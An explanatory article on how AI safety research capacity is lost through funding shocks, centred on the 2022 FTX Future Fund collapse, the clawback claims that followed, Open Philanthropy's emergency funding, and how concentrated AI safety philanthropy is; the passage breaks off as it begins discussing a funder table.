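# How AI safety capacity is lost through funding shocks and team dissolutions

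## What AI safety capacity consists of and how it can be lost

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether the systems act against their makers' intentions, malfunction or are misused. It includes technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and work on policy, regulation and the conduct of AI companies.

AI safety capacity consists of the field's skilled people, knowledge, working organisations, money, and access to computing power and AI models. Most of this takes years to build, but some of it has disappeared in days or months. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. It is hard to say how much the field lost in such cases, because a researcher who loses one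 job in AI safety may take another, and a second funder may pick up a grant that the first can no longer pay.

AI safety has no sharp boundary. The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced ahead of a summit in India, includes effects on jobs, human autonomy and the environment, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). People who measure the field's size usually define it more narrowly, around severe risks from the most advanced systems.

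### The parts of capacity

The times in this table are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements.

| Part | Time to build | How fast it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Months for an experienced engineer to become useful; several years for a newcomer to lead research | Weeks, the length of a notice period |
| Written knowledge | Years | Slowly, as AI methods change |
| Tacit knowledge (know-how that people hold through practice and have not written down) | Years of working together | The day its holders leave |
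| Working organisations | One to three years to hire, settle on a programme and earn trust | Months, once the money or the leaders go |
| Money | Years for a funder to form a strategy and hire people to carry it out | Days, in a bankruptcy |
| Computing power | Months, if the money is there | One budget decision |
| Access to models | Months or years of building trust with a developer | One decision by that developer |

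People are the part of AI safety capacity that takes longest to build. Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, writes that researchers take a long time to train, that many drop out along the way, and that they often learn as apprentices to mentors, who are scarce. He was defending his own programme's choices, but if he is right about the mentors, then when a senior researcher leaves, the field loses both that person's work and the junior researchers they would have trained.

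The parts also depend on one another. Suppose a team inside a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) is studying how a model's behaviour changes during training. The study requires an unreleased model and a lot of computing power. If the team's members move to a nonprofit that has neither, they keep their skills and their careers in AI safety, but the study stops.

### How many people work on AI safety, and where

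The most detailed public list comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one), up from about 400 in his estimate for 2022. Of these, 604 did technical work at 67 organisations and 500 did non-technical work at 49. Sorting the active technical entries on his list by type of employer gives roughly this picture:

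| Employer | Technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, smaller companies and independents | about 330 | 55% |
| Universities | about 130 | 22% |
| Frontier developers (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies (nearly all at the UK AI Security Institute) | 51 | 8% |

Governments weigh more heavily in the non-technical half, where the largest single entry is the European AI Office, with 50 people.

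McAleese's numbers are rough estimates. He looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. One commenter noticed that his figures for past years keep rising as he discovers people who were already in the field then, and inferred that the true current number may be 50 to 100% higher than his count.

The developers' figures look especially low beside a newer count. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for a March 2026 Bloomberg column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Of these, 119 were at Anthropic, three times McAleese's number. Glass.ai's count is higher partly because it included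 people on temporary fellowships and participants in bug bounty schemes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones.

Broader guesses run to several thousand. Kidd gives 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. Todd considers only misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and is confident that the number is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. All three know the field well, but none provides a list that others could check. A range of 1,100 to 4,000 is about as precise as the public evidence allows.

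McAleese's list gives each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding, which limits its use for studying losses more than undercounting does. OpenAI, for example, has 15 technical safety staff in both 2016 and 2025, and the list would not show if the team had doubled and then halved in between. Only the closure of a whole organisation counts as a loss. The technical list includes three closed organisations, all of which closed in 2024, with 25 people in total.

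### Why people build capacity ahead of need

If a critical period comes, when developers are close to building systems that could do catastrophic damage, the people able to help will mostly be those the field has already trained, working in organisations that already exist. Even if a funder can double a budget in a week, it takes years to double the number of people who know how to spend it.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned this thought into a mathematical model. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) arrives safely. Each year the funder saves some money, spends some on research and spends some on influence over the companies building AI. Research and influence are stocks.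 Spending adds to them, and they depreciate. With the central parameter values, the two equations come to:

dR/dt = s^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × u^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here R is the stock of research and s is the yearly spending on it, while I is the stock of influence and u is the spending on it. The factor c is competition, which makes influence more expensive as more groups seek it. The exponents on spending are small, so returns diminish steeply, and doubling the research budget raises the yearly addition to research by only 23%. Another formula combines the two stocks into "preparedness", and the probability of a good outcome rises along an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows.

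The depreciation rates matter most here. Cook estimates that influence decays at 25% a year, a half-life of 2.8 years, because developers that listen to the safety community may lose ground to others that do not. Research decays at 3% a year, a half-life of about 23 years (the post has "-0-03", clearly a misprint). Both rates are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1% to 20% a year for research and 15% to 300% for influence. The estimates are Cook's own, and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Cook says, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more."

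An annual loss rate of 3% may be too low. Cook and Corlouer guess that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. At a loss of 3% a year, 43% would still be useful by then. Their research stock also includes researchers, who change jobs faster than papers go out of date.

Diminishing returns imply that interruptions in funding reduce research output even if the total budget stays the same, a consequence Cook and Corlouer do not draw out. In this model, leaving depreciation aside, a funder who spends the same sum in each of two years adds two units of research. One who spends double in the first year and nothing in the second adds 1.23 units, or 38% less for the same money. The cost of dismissing a team and hiring another would add to the loss.

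Cook and Corlouer also consider what happens if funders learn from a "fire alarm" that AGI is about half a year away. They assume that money would do very little by then, because only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the information and tools to do useful work. In their model, doubling research spending during the alarm adds under 4% to output, whereas doubling the stock of research built up beforehand adds 23%. These figures are assumptions built into the model, not results from it, but they make about as precise a case for building capacity early as anyone has made.

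The argument for saving money rather than spending it now is that it grows, and a later funder will know better what to buy. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer allowed for growth of 20% a year, falling towards 8.5%, and still concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year. The actual rate was at most 3%. Their second model separates resources that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from direct work that soon loses its value. It favours building up capacity first and drawing it down later, with the heaviest drawdown starting after the single most likely year for AGI. One reader who commented on the paper found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer explained that waiting is worthwhile as long as the movement grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI declines.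 The result therefore depends on the assumed growth rate, which starts at 40% a year.

Building capacity and doing urgent work overlap. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* points out that a research community assembled for an early deadline can turn to other problems if the deadline passes. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that an hour spent bringing people into the field may enable many hours of direct work. How many depends on the share of those people who stay.

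In work published on 24 October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated the wealth behind effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that then supplied most AI safety funding, at $32.3 billion. Of that, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks later. Their main model assumed that money grew smoothly, so it could not represent such a collapse. In an extension dated 29 November, Cook let capital fall as well as rise and found that the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6% a year.

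### A simple model with sudden losses

Research and influence, in that model, wear away gradually. Nothing removes a third of the researchers at a stroke. A cruder model makes room for that:

stock next year = stock this year − routine attrition − shock losses + new entrants

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 people join a hypothetical field each year and 10% of its members leave. The field settles at 200 people, when 20 join and 20 leave each year. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance each year of a shock that removes a further 30% of members. Shocks then remove an average of 3% a year, which raises total losses to 13% and lowers the field's long-run average size to about 154 people (20 divided by 0.13). To bring the average back to 200, the field would have to recruit 26 people a year.

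The field's long-run average size understates the problem for anyone who worries about a critical period. A field of 200 people that suffers a shock has 140 the following year, and 104 if a second shock follows immediately. The gap left by a shock closes by only a tenth each year, so it takes between six and seven years to halve. If the critical period falls in those years, the field will be short-staffed during it.

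A growing field recovers faster. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to technical staff, and at that pace a field would regain a 30% loss in a little under two years. That assumes growth resumes immediately, which is doubtful after a funding shock because the lack of money that ends jobs also stops hiring. Headcount also overstates recovery because it doesn't measure experience. In the steady field of 200, the average person has nine years' service. If 60 typical members leave and 60 newcomers replace them, headcount returns to 200 but average service falls to 6.3 years.

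Three features of an organisation or field affect how often shocks occur and how much capacity is lost. Runway is the number of months an organisation can operate on the money it already holds. Funder concentration is how much of a field's money comes from one or a few sources. Key-person risk is the risk that a team or programme fails because one or two people leave.

Organisations that share a funder are more likely to close at the same time. If ten equal organisations each have a 10% chance of losing their funding in a given year, the expected loss is one organisation a year, whether they have ten separate funders or share one. With separate funders, closures usually come one or two at a time, and the surviving organisations can hire the people who lose their jobs. But if a shared funder withdraws, all ten close together and none of them can hire the others' staff.

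### Lost to the organisation or lost to the field

An organisation loses capacity when people leave it, but the field loses capacity only if they or their work stop contributing to AI safety anywhere. Suppose a company dissolves a safety team of 20. Eight move to other safety teams in the same company, six join safety organisations elsewhere, and six go into unrelated work. The company has lost 12 people and the field has lost six. With routine attrition at 10% a year, two of the 20 would probably have left the field anyway, so the dissolution accounts for about four of the six.

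The field can also lose a researcher without the organisation losing an employee. This happens when a company reassigns someone from safety to product development at the same salary.

After a team ends, its members' later jobs are the easiest evidence to collect, from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and announcements. But knowing where someone works reveals little about what they can still do there without their old colleagues, computing power or model access. Publications are more direct evidence of continued work, but they lag. A paper that appears six months after a team ends usually reports research from before then, so a fair check has to wait a year or two. Even then, a lack of papers is weak evidence about someone whose company publishes little. Abandoned projects are the most informative evidence and the hardest to find, because organisations seldom announce that they have dropped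 a research programme. The signs are indirect, such as a promised result that never appears, code that nobody maintains, or a line of research that no other group takes up.

The three closures on McAleese's technical list show why this further evidence is needed. The list gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, ten technical staff and a closing date of 2024. The institute survived but changed its work, and it also appears on his non-technical list, under advocacy, with five staff. The lists do not show how many of the ten stayed on as advocates, how many took their research elsewhere and how many gave it up. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and an alignment research group at New York University have closing dates and no second entry. Those two closures alone would suggest that the field lost 15 people, but some or all of them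 may be counted under other organisations in the same spreadsheet.

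## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022

The FTX Future Fund paid for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI safety. It opened in late February 2022 and stopped operating on 10 November that year. In that time, the foundation behind it became a major funder of organisations concerned with the long-term future, according to Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

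### A fund designed to spend quickly

Most of the Future Fund's money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had decided at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it away. Three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions. All four owed their fortunes to the same group of companies, so the fund was not much safer with four donors than with one.

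Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement. Avital Balwit had joined by June. In its launch announcement, the Future Fund (2022) said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. A team that small can't vet that much spending in the usual way, and the fund's main aim for 2022 was to test methods of giving that could expand to a very large scale.

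One method was a three-week open call that drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69. Another was regranting, in which the fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. These regrantors proposed grants, and the fund checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. Staff also found 25 projects themselves. In a June update, the Future Fund (2022) reported about $26 million in grants from the open call, $31 million from regranting and $73 million for projects found by staff, so the conventional method still accounted for more money than the two experiments combined.

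Regranting was the funding stream the team liked best. It quickly reached people the fund would not otherwise have heard of. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and proposed a grant, which the fund approved within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a job at a law firm. AI safety had many such recipients. One researcher received $37,500, another received $42,600 for salary and computing, and more than 20 university students received $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer projects, most of them in AI safety. These recipients had often just given up another job or plan, and few would have had savings comparable to an organisation's reserves.

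### Money paid, promised and hoped for

Published totals for the Future Fund differ by a factor of ten because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| The most the fund thought it could spend in 2022 | $1 billion |
| Money set aside for regrantors to award | over $100 million |
| Grants and investments awarded by the June update | about $132 million, in 262 awards |
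| Further awards described in June as likely soon | about $25 million |
| Commitments by September, on the fund's website | over $160 million |
| Money that had reached recipients by November | no public total |

The June and September figures are consistent, since $132 million plus $25 million is $157 million, but neither is a total of payments. Four days after the team resigned, *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists* (Service, 2022) reported that it was unclear how much of the $132 million had been paid. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry gives "around $100 million", which is lower than either of the fund's own figures and has no breakdown. The best-supported conclusion is that the fund had committed about $160 million by the autumn and had paid an unknown part of it.

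These sums also include investments, such as $10 million in the vaccine company HelixNano, and cover causes from biosecurity to economic growth. By June the fund had classed 76 awards worth $20 million as artificial intelligence, which was 29% of its awards and 15% of the money awarded. Regrantors had made 60 of the 76, worth $11 million. These probably included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. If so, the other 59 averaged about $100,000.

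*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a later article by the education company DeepLearning.AI that relays *New York Times* reporting, gives $30 million as the amount the fund had earmarked for AI safety. Awards made over the summer could account for the extra $10 million, or the journalists may have sorted the grants differently. The fund's own AI category was fairly narrow. Its staff had made only one AI grant by June, worth $5 million, so their $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers publish, must have counted under another heading. A fair reading of the evidence is between $20 million and $30 million for AI work in the strict sense, with some millions more for the institutions around it.

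The same article also reports a much larger total of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was FTX's purchase of shares in the AI developer Anthropic, and counting it as a lost grant makes the damage to AI safety look almost 18 times as large as it was. When FTX failed, Anthropic kept the money and the bankrupt estate kept the shares. The estate sold about two-thirds of them in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest a few months later for about $450 million. The total of some $1.3 billion went towards repaying FTX's creditors. The estate would have received far more if it had kept the shares longer, given Anthropic's later value.

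### The resignation

In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported on the ties between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November in an open letter, which a journalist posted on Twitter (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

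Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded them. They said the fund would probably fail to honour many committed grants. They gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in their personal capacities, since they no longer worked for the fund.

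Grantees who had been promised money now had claims on a bankrupt group, with no one left to process them. Those who had already been paid might have to return the money.

### How clawback works

In a clawback, a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company paid out before the bankruptcy. Clawback exists because a failing company could otherwise give away money it owes to creditors, or pay it to favoured parties at other creditors' expense. Under the US Bankruptcy Code, it works roughly as follows.

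1. When a company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes an estate, which managers run for the benefit of those it owes. They may sue to undo some of the company's earlier payments.
2. If a payment settled an existing debt while the company was insolvent, the estate can usually reach back 90 days, or a year if the recipient was an insider. For FTX the 90 days began on 13 August 2022.
3. For gifts and other one-sided payments the period is two years, which for FTX began in November 2020. The estate can also rely on state laws, many of which reach back four years. Every grant the Future Fund ever made falls inside both periods.
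4. To recover such a payment, the estate can show that the payer intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Alternatively, it can show that the payer was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value in return. This second route requires no proof of bad intent on anyone's part.
5. A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it gave value for it. Where the money first went through another body, such as a foundation, the estate may pursue later recipients too, though those who gave value in good faith and without knowledge of the problem have a defence.
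6. The estate generally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring these claims, so in this case until November 2024.

Honest grantees were exposed to recovery claims mainly because of the requirement to have given value in return for the money. Anthropic had given shares in return for FTX's $500 million, but a research group gives its donor nothing comparable. Congress has protected many charitable donations from recovery, but the protection covers only gifts by individuals, generally up to 15% of their yearly income, and it doesn't apply if the donor meant to defraud creditors. It was therefore unlikely to cover grants from a corporate group accused of fraud.

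Suppose a research group received $500,000 in May 2022 and had spent $200,000 of it by November. If it keeps spending and the estate later demands the full sum, the group owes $500,000 and has nothing left. If it stops, it still has $300,000 to offer in a settlement, but its staff go unpaid. A cautious director stops spending, perhaps for as long as two years, and the research ends as if the grant had never arrived. In one respect this group is worse off than one that was only promised a grant, because a group that received no money owes nothing.

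Some grantees also thought they should return the money whether or not a court could make them. One person who commented on Open Philanthropy's call for emergency applications called this "moral clawback risk", to distinguish it from the legal risk. Another asked whether Open Philanthropy could promise to cover any clawbacks, which might cost little and would let people get back to work. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy did not expect to do this. The commenter who had written of moral clawback thought a guarantee could itself lead to lawsuits, because claimants are more willing to sue, and less willing to settle for a small sum, when a wealthy funder stands behind the defendant.

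### Who gave money back

The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as their makers intend, had received $1.25 million. It announced that it would return all of it, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

In October 2023, the FTX estate's lawyers told the bankruptcy court that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and asked for power to demand its records. By 2024 the estate was also seeking about $5 million from Lightcone and the charity that housed it.

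The largest of these cases involved Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In December 2023 it agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Future Fund's June update had listed about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its biggest awards, so the settlement in effect reversed that award and several others.

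Only part of that $26.8 million was related to AI safety. But the four cases total almost $40 million, more than the $30 million the fund had reportedly earmarked for AI safety. They also changed who bore the loss, because an organisation that has spent a grant on salaries can repay it only with money from someone else. Donors who gave to such groups in 2023 or 2024 were therefore partly repaying FTX's customers, without having chosen to.

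### The rescue

Open Philanthropy, the only large funder of AI safety left after the Future Fund collapsed, had no money in FTX. On the day the Future Fund's team resigned, Open Philanthropy said it would honour its existing commitments and pay for whatever its core grantees needed to avoid damaging disruption. But when AI safety groups most needed another funder, it also paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, explained that if all of FTX's grantees sought funding, Open Philanthropy would have many more applicants and have to accept a smaller share of them.

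On 16 November, Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from Future Fund grantees who had never received their money, those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for creditors, and anyone else affected. The form was short, and one applicant noted that the instructions were to attach the old Future Fund proposal and write nothing new. Urgent cases came first, and others could expect an answer within about six weeks. Reviewers applied the same standard as for any other grant, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and Open Philanthropy warned that a sizeable fraction of applicants might not get funding.

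Open Philanthropy also looked for other donors. It could reply only to those who might give more than $250,000, though Bastian Stern, who worked on the effort, described it as open to anyone with six figures or more. These donors could contribute to Open Philanthropy's effort or have suitable applications forwarded to them. Stern described the first option as "effectively funging us", meaning that a donor's contribution would mostly free Open Philanthropy's own money for something else. Smaller funders also helped. Nonlinear, a small incubator for AI safety projects, offered bridge grants of under $10,000.

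The total cost of the rescue is not public. Open Philanthropy reports spending $753,162 on career transitions for individual Future Fund grantees, and lists its grants to organisations individually elsewhere. If each person received about as much as the two AI researchers mentioned earlier, that sum would have covered 19 people. This estimate is crude, and the recipients worked in several fields, but it suggests that this part of the programme helped tens of people. Rescuing individuals was cheap by the sector's standards. As of June, all 119 of the Future Fund's awards below $50,000 had totalled only $2 million.

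Readers of Open Philanthropy's first announcement disagreed about how generous it should be to the Future Fund's grantees. One argued that each extra dollar should do unusually much good, because the researchers, the ideas and the vetting were still there and only the money was missing. This reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could begin by asking the Future Fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about. Another objected that FTX's approval did not prove a project worth funding, and that giving weak projects three months' money to wind down would be a better use of scarce funds than continuing to support them. Both could be right about different grants. The Future Fund had chosen grants quickly and had deliberately taken chances on people it didn't know, so it probably funded more weak projects than most funders, along with some good ones that no other funder had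 found.

To set a new bar for longtermist grants, Open Philanthropy's team leaders ranked nearly all of those it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-related funders. They asked, in effect, which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. They then divided the ranking into tiers and worked out how many they could afford. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published by Open Philanthropy on 30 January 2023, reports that about 40% of its own recent grants by value would still clearly qualify, and another 30% would qualify under some conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would pass. The pause had lasted about seven weeks and ended about a month before publication.

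That 55% is the best public measure of how much harder it became to get money, but FTX's collapse explains only part of the change. Berger (2023) wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value over 2022 as share prices fell. A funder that plans to spend everything within a fixed time has to cut its annual spending in proportion to such a loss. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, which is $800 million a year from $10 billion but $400 million from $5 billion. Open Philanthropy could avoid cutting its longtermist budget because it had been spending well below such a limit. But the funding bar would have risen somewhat in 2023 even if FTX had been sound, and Karnofsky named the growing number of good applicants as a further reason.

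### What happened to the money and the people

Despite the higher bar, Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist giving to stay level or rise. Its grants across all causes had grown from about $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, and *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reported annual giving of more than $750 million. But even if the whole increase of roughly $100 million after 2022 had gone to the Future Fund's causes, it would have been less than the $160 million that the Future Fund had committed in about half a year. And most of Open Philanthropy's money went to global health, farm animals and other work unrelated to AI.

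AI safety alone fared better. The Future Fund's AI grants were worth perhaps $20 million to $30 million, an amount that a funder of Open Philanthropy's size could replace if it chose to. By McAleese's estimates, the field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025. That growth required substantial funding, though part of it came from companies and governments. Particular projects could also have failed while the field as a whole grew.

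The organisations with the largest known exposure survived. The Alignment Research Center continued after giving up its grant. The Center for AI Safety also continued, and in May 2023 it published a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Lightcone still runs LessWrong. Effective Ventures decided to break up and let its projects become independent charities, and the two best known projects continued.

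The number of individuals who left AI safety because of the collapse is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a follow-up of the Future Fund's grantees. Students and career changers were the most likely to leave. They had no employer in the field, often had no publications to show the next funder, and had good alternatives. For example, a software engineer who had planned a year of independent research could go back to software engineering. That loss would not appear in any list of AI safety staff, because the engineer had never been on one.

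The collapse also ended the fund's regranting program, which had given budgets to more than 100 regrantors who knew people a central office did not. Over half of them had made no grant by June, and the fund had planned to evaluate the experiment in October, a month before the fund collapsed. Its staff had learned which regrantors were good at the job and how much checking their proposals needed. The June update records some of this and is unusually frank about what had disappointed the staff, but the rest was tacit knowledge that was lost as the team dispersed.

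### Damage to the field's reputation

Before November 2022, Bankman-Fried was the most famous donor in effective altruism, which AI safety relied on for both researchers and money, so his disgrace also affected people who had never received anything from him. In a post on 10 November, Karnofsky declined to judge the reports of fraud. Three days later he added that he now thought fraud very likely and was furious at FTX's leaders. He also said that raising enough money for good causes could not justify fraud.

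The suspicion that some of the movement's leaders had been warned did more harm inside the movement. In comments under the resignation letter, former employees of Alameda Research said that a large part of its staff had left together in 2018. One recalled complaints about reckless risk-taking and poor control over money, and had told friends at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail. This person had also heard that others took their concerns to leaders of the movement, but had no part in those conversations and would not name anyone. Another former employee, posting anonymously, thought that some of the accusations circulating were exaggerated and saw "no elaborate conspiracy".

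A commenter speaking for Lightcone wrote that almost everyone in the movement's leadership he had talked to told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people. None of them expected fraud on this scale, and those who passed on warnings seemed afraid of retaliation and asked him not to name them. Lightcone took the Future Fund's money anyway. He reasoned that it was better to spend the money of someone he distrusted than that of a donor he respected, and he also expected more independence from FTX than from other funders. In hindsight, this reasoning left out the chance that recipients would have to return the money and would share in the embarrassment.

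These accounts come from a few people, some of them anonymous, in the days after the collapse, and people who felt betrayed had more reason to write than those who did not. They are still good evidence that trust within the movement suffered. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys the movement, also found lower satisfaction and less trust in leaders after the collapse, in a larger sample. Evidence of harm outside the movement is much weaker. Critics of AI safety have used FTX against it, but governments began to take the subject seriously in 2023, and Britain set up its AI safety institute within a year of the bankruptcy. If AI safety researchers lost opportunities because of the scandal, they did not lose the most important ones, though nobody can tell whether those opportunities would have been greater without it.

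### A brief shock or lasting damage

Some people consider the shock brief because Open Philanthropy's pause lasted seven weeks, the main organisations survived and the field later grew. Others see lasting damage in the lawsuits that ran into 2024, the higher bar for grants, and the loss of a funder that might have given hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing 2023 with different baselines.

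One way to estimate the loss is to suppose that the Future Fund had continued. If it had kept committing $160 million a year and spent 15% of that on AI, AI safety would have received $24 million a year. At an assumed cost of $150,000 per person, that would pay for 160 people, or 40% of McAleese's estimate for the whole field in 2022. By this estimate the loss was large, and it was lasting because no comparable donor appeared in the following two years.

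The fund could not have carried on, because FTX did not have the money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. It makes more sense to compare what happened with a world in which FTX had never given anything, and in that world the field would never have had much of what it appeared to lose. The field also kept some benefits, including finished research and people who used a few months' grant to enter AI safety and then found other support. But the collapse also led to abandoned plans, frozen projects, legal costs, repayments and distrust. For AI safety, as distinct from effective altruism as a whole, these harms were probably modest in money and fell mostly on people at the start of their careers.

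The collapse had the lasting effect of leaving the field with one very large philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, after it had briefly had two. By Cook and Corlouer's count, Bankman-Fried's fortune had been more than half of effective altruism's wealth. Once it was gone, projects that Open Philanthropy turned down had few other sources of funding.

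## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as the dominant funder

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Moskovitz and Tuna still supply most of its money. When Coefficient Giving began making AI safety grants about ten years ago, few other funders were interested in the subject, so it became the leading funder more or less by default.

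Coefficient Giving has since more than doubled its annual commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its leaders think that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect other donors to bring in a lot of money, and want organisations to be ready to use it.

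Coefficient Giving says the growth came later than it should have. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one full-time employee, had been funding some of that research in the meantime.

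### How a decision reaches a grantee

Good Ventures holds most of the money but, at least while Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, had no full-time staff and relied on recommendations from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. A grant therefore starts with a Coefficient Giving staff member, who investigates a group and recommends a sum. Staff usually find groups through their own research, though some programmes take applications and promise an answer within three months. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person at Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures sometimes turns down grants that the staff consider outstanding.

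Coefficient Giving can make funding decisions quickly. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Its decisions can also be hard for a grantee to influence, because a group may satisfy the staff completely and still lose its funding if Moskovitz and Tuna no longer want to support that kind of work.

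### How concentrated the money is

Manifund, a website where donors fund AI safety projects in public, keeps a list of the field's main philanthropic funders. These figures, many of which are estimates, come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
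| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Not stated; it does not seek donations | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
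| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors who use its website | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | Public donations | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) reduces such a list to one number. To calculate it, express each funder's share of the total as a percentage, square it, and add the squares. For 2025 this gives:

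72.2² + 10.6² + 6.2² + 5.3² + 2.6² + 1.8² + 1.1² + 0.2² ≈ 5,400

Coefficient Giving's 72% share accounts for about 5,200 points of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for 2025. Its expected share in 2026 is 54%, and the index would fall to about 3,300. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, although they were written for companies that compete for customers. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same value, which is a little under two for 2025 and about three for 2026.

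Most of this improvement has yet to happen. As of September, Coefficient Giving was on course for its $1 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Macroscopic's figure is the most it plans to give, and Astralis had raised about $60 million of its $100 million by August. If the other four funders gave half the expected amounts, Coefficient Giving's share would be 65% and the index would be about 4,460.

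The table has other weaknesses:

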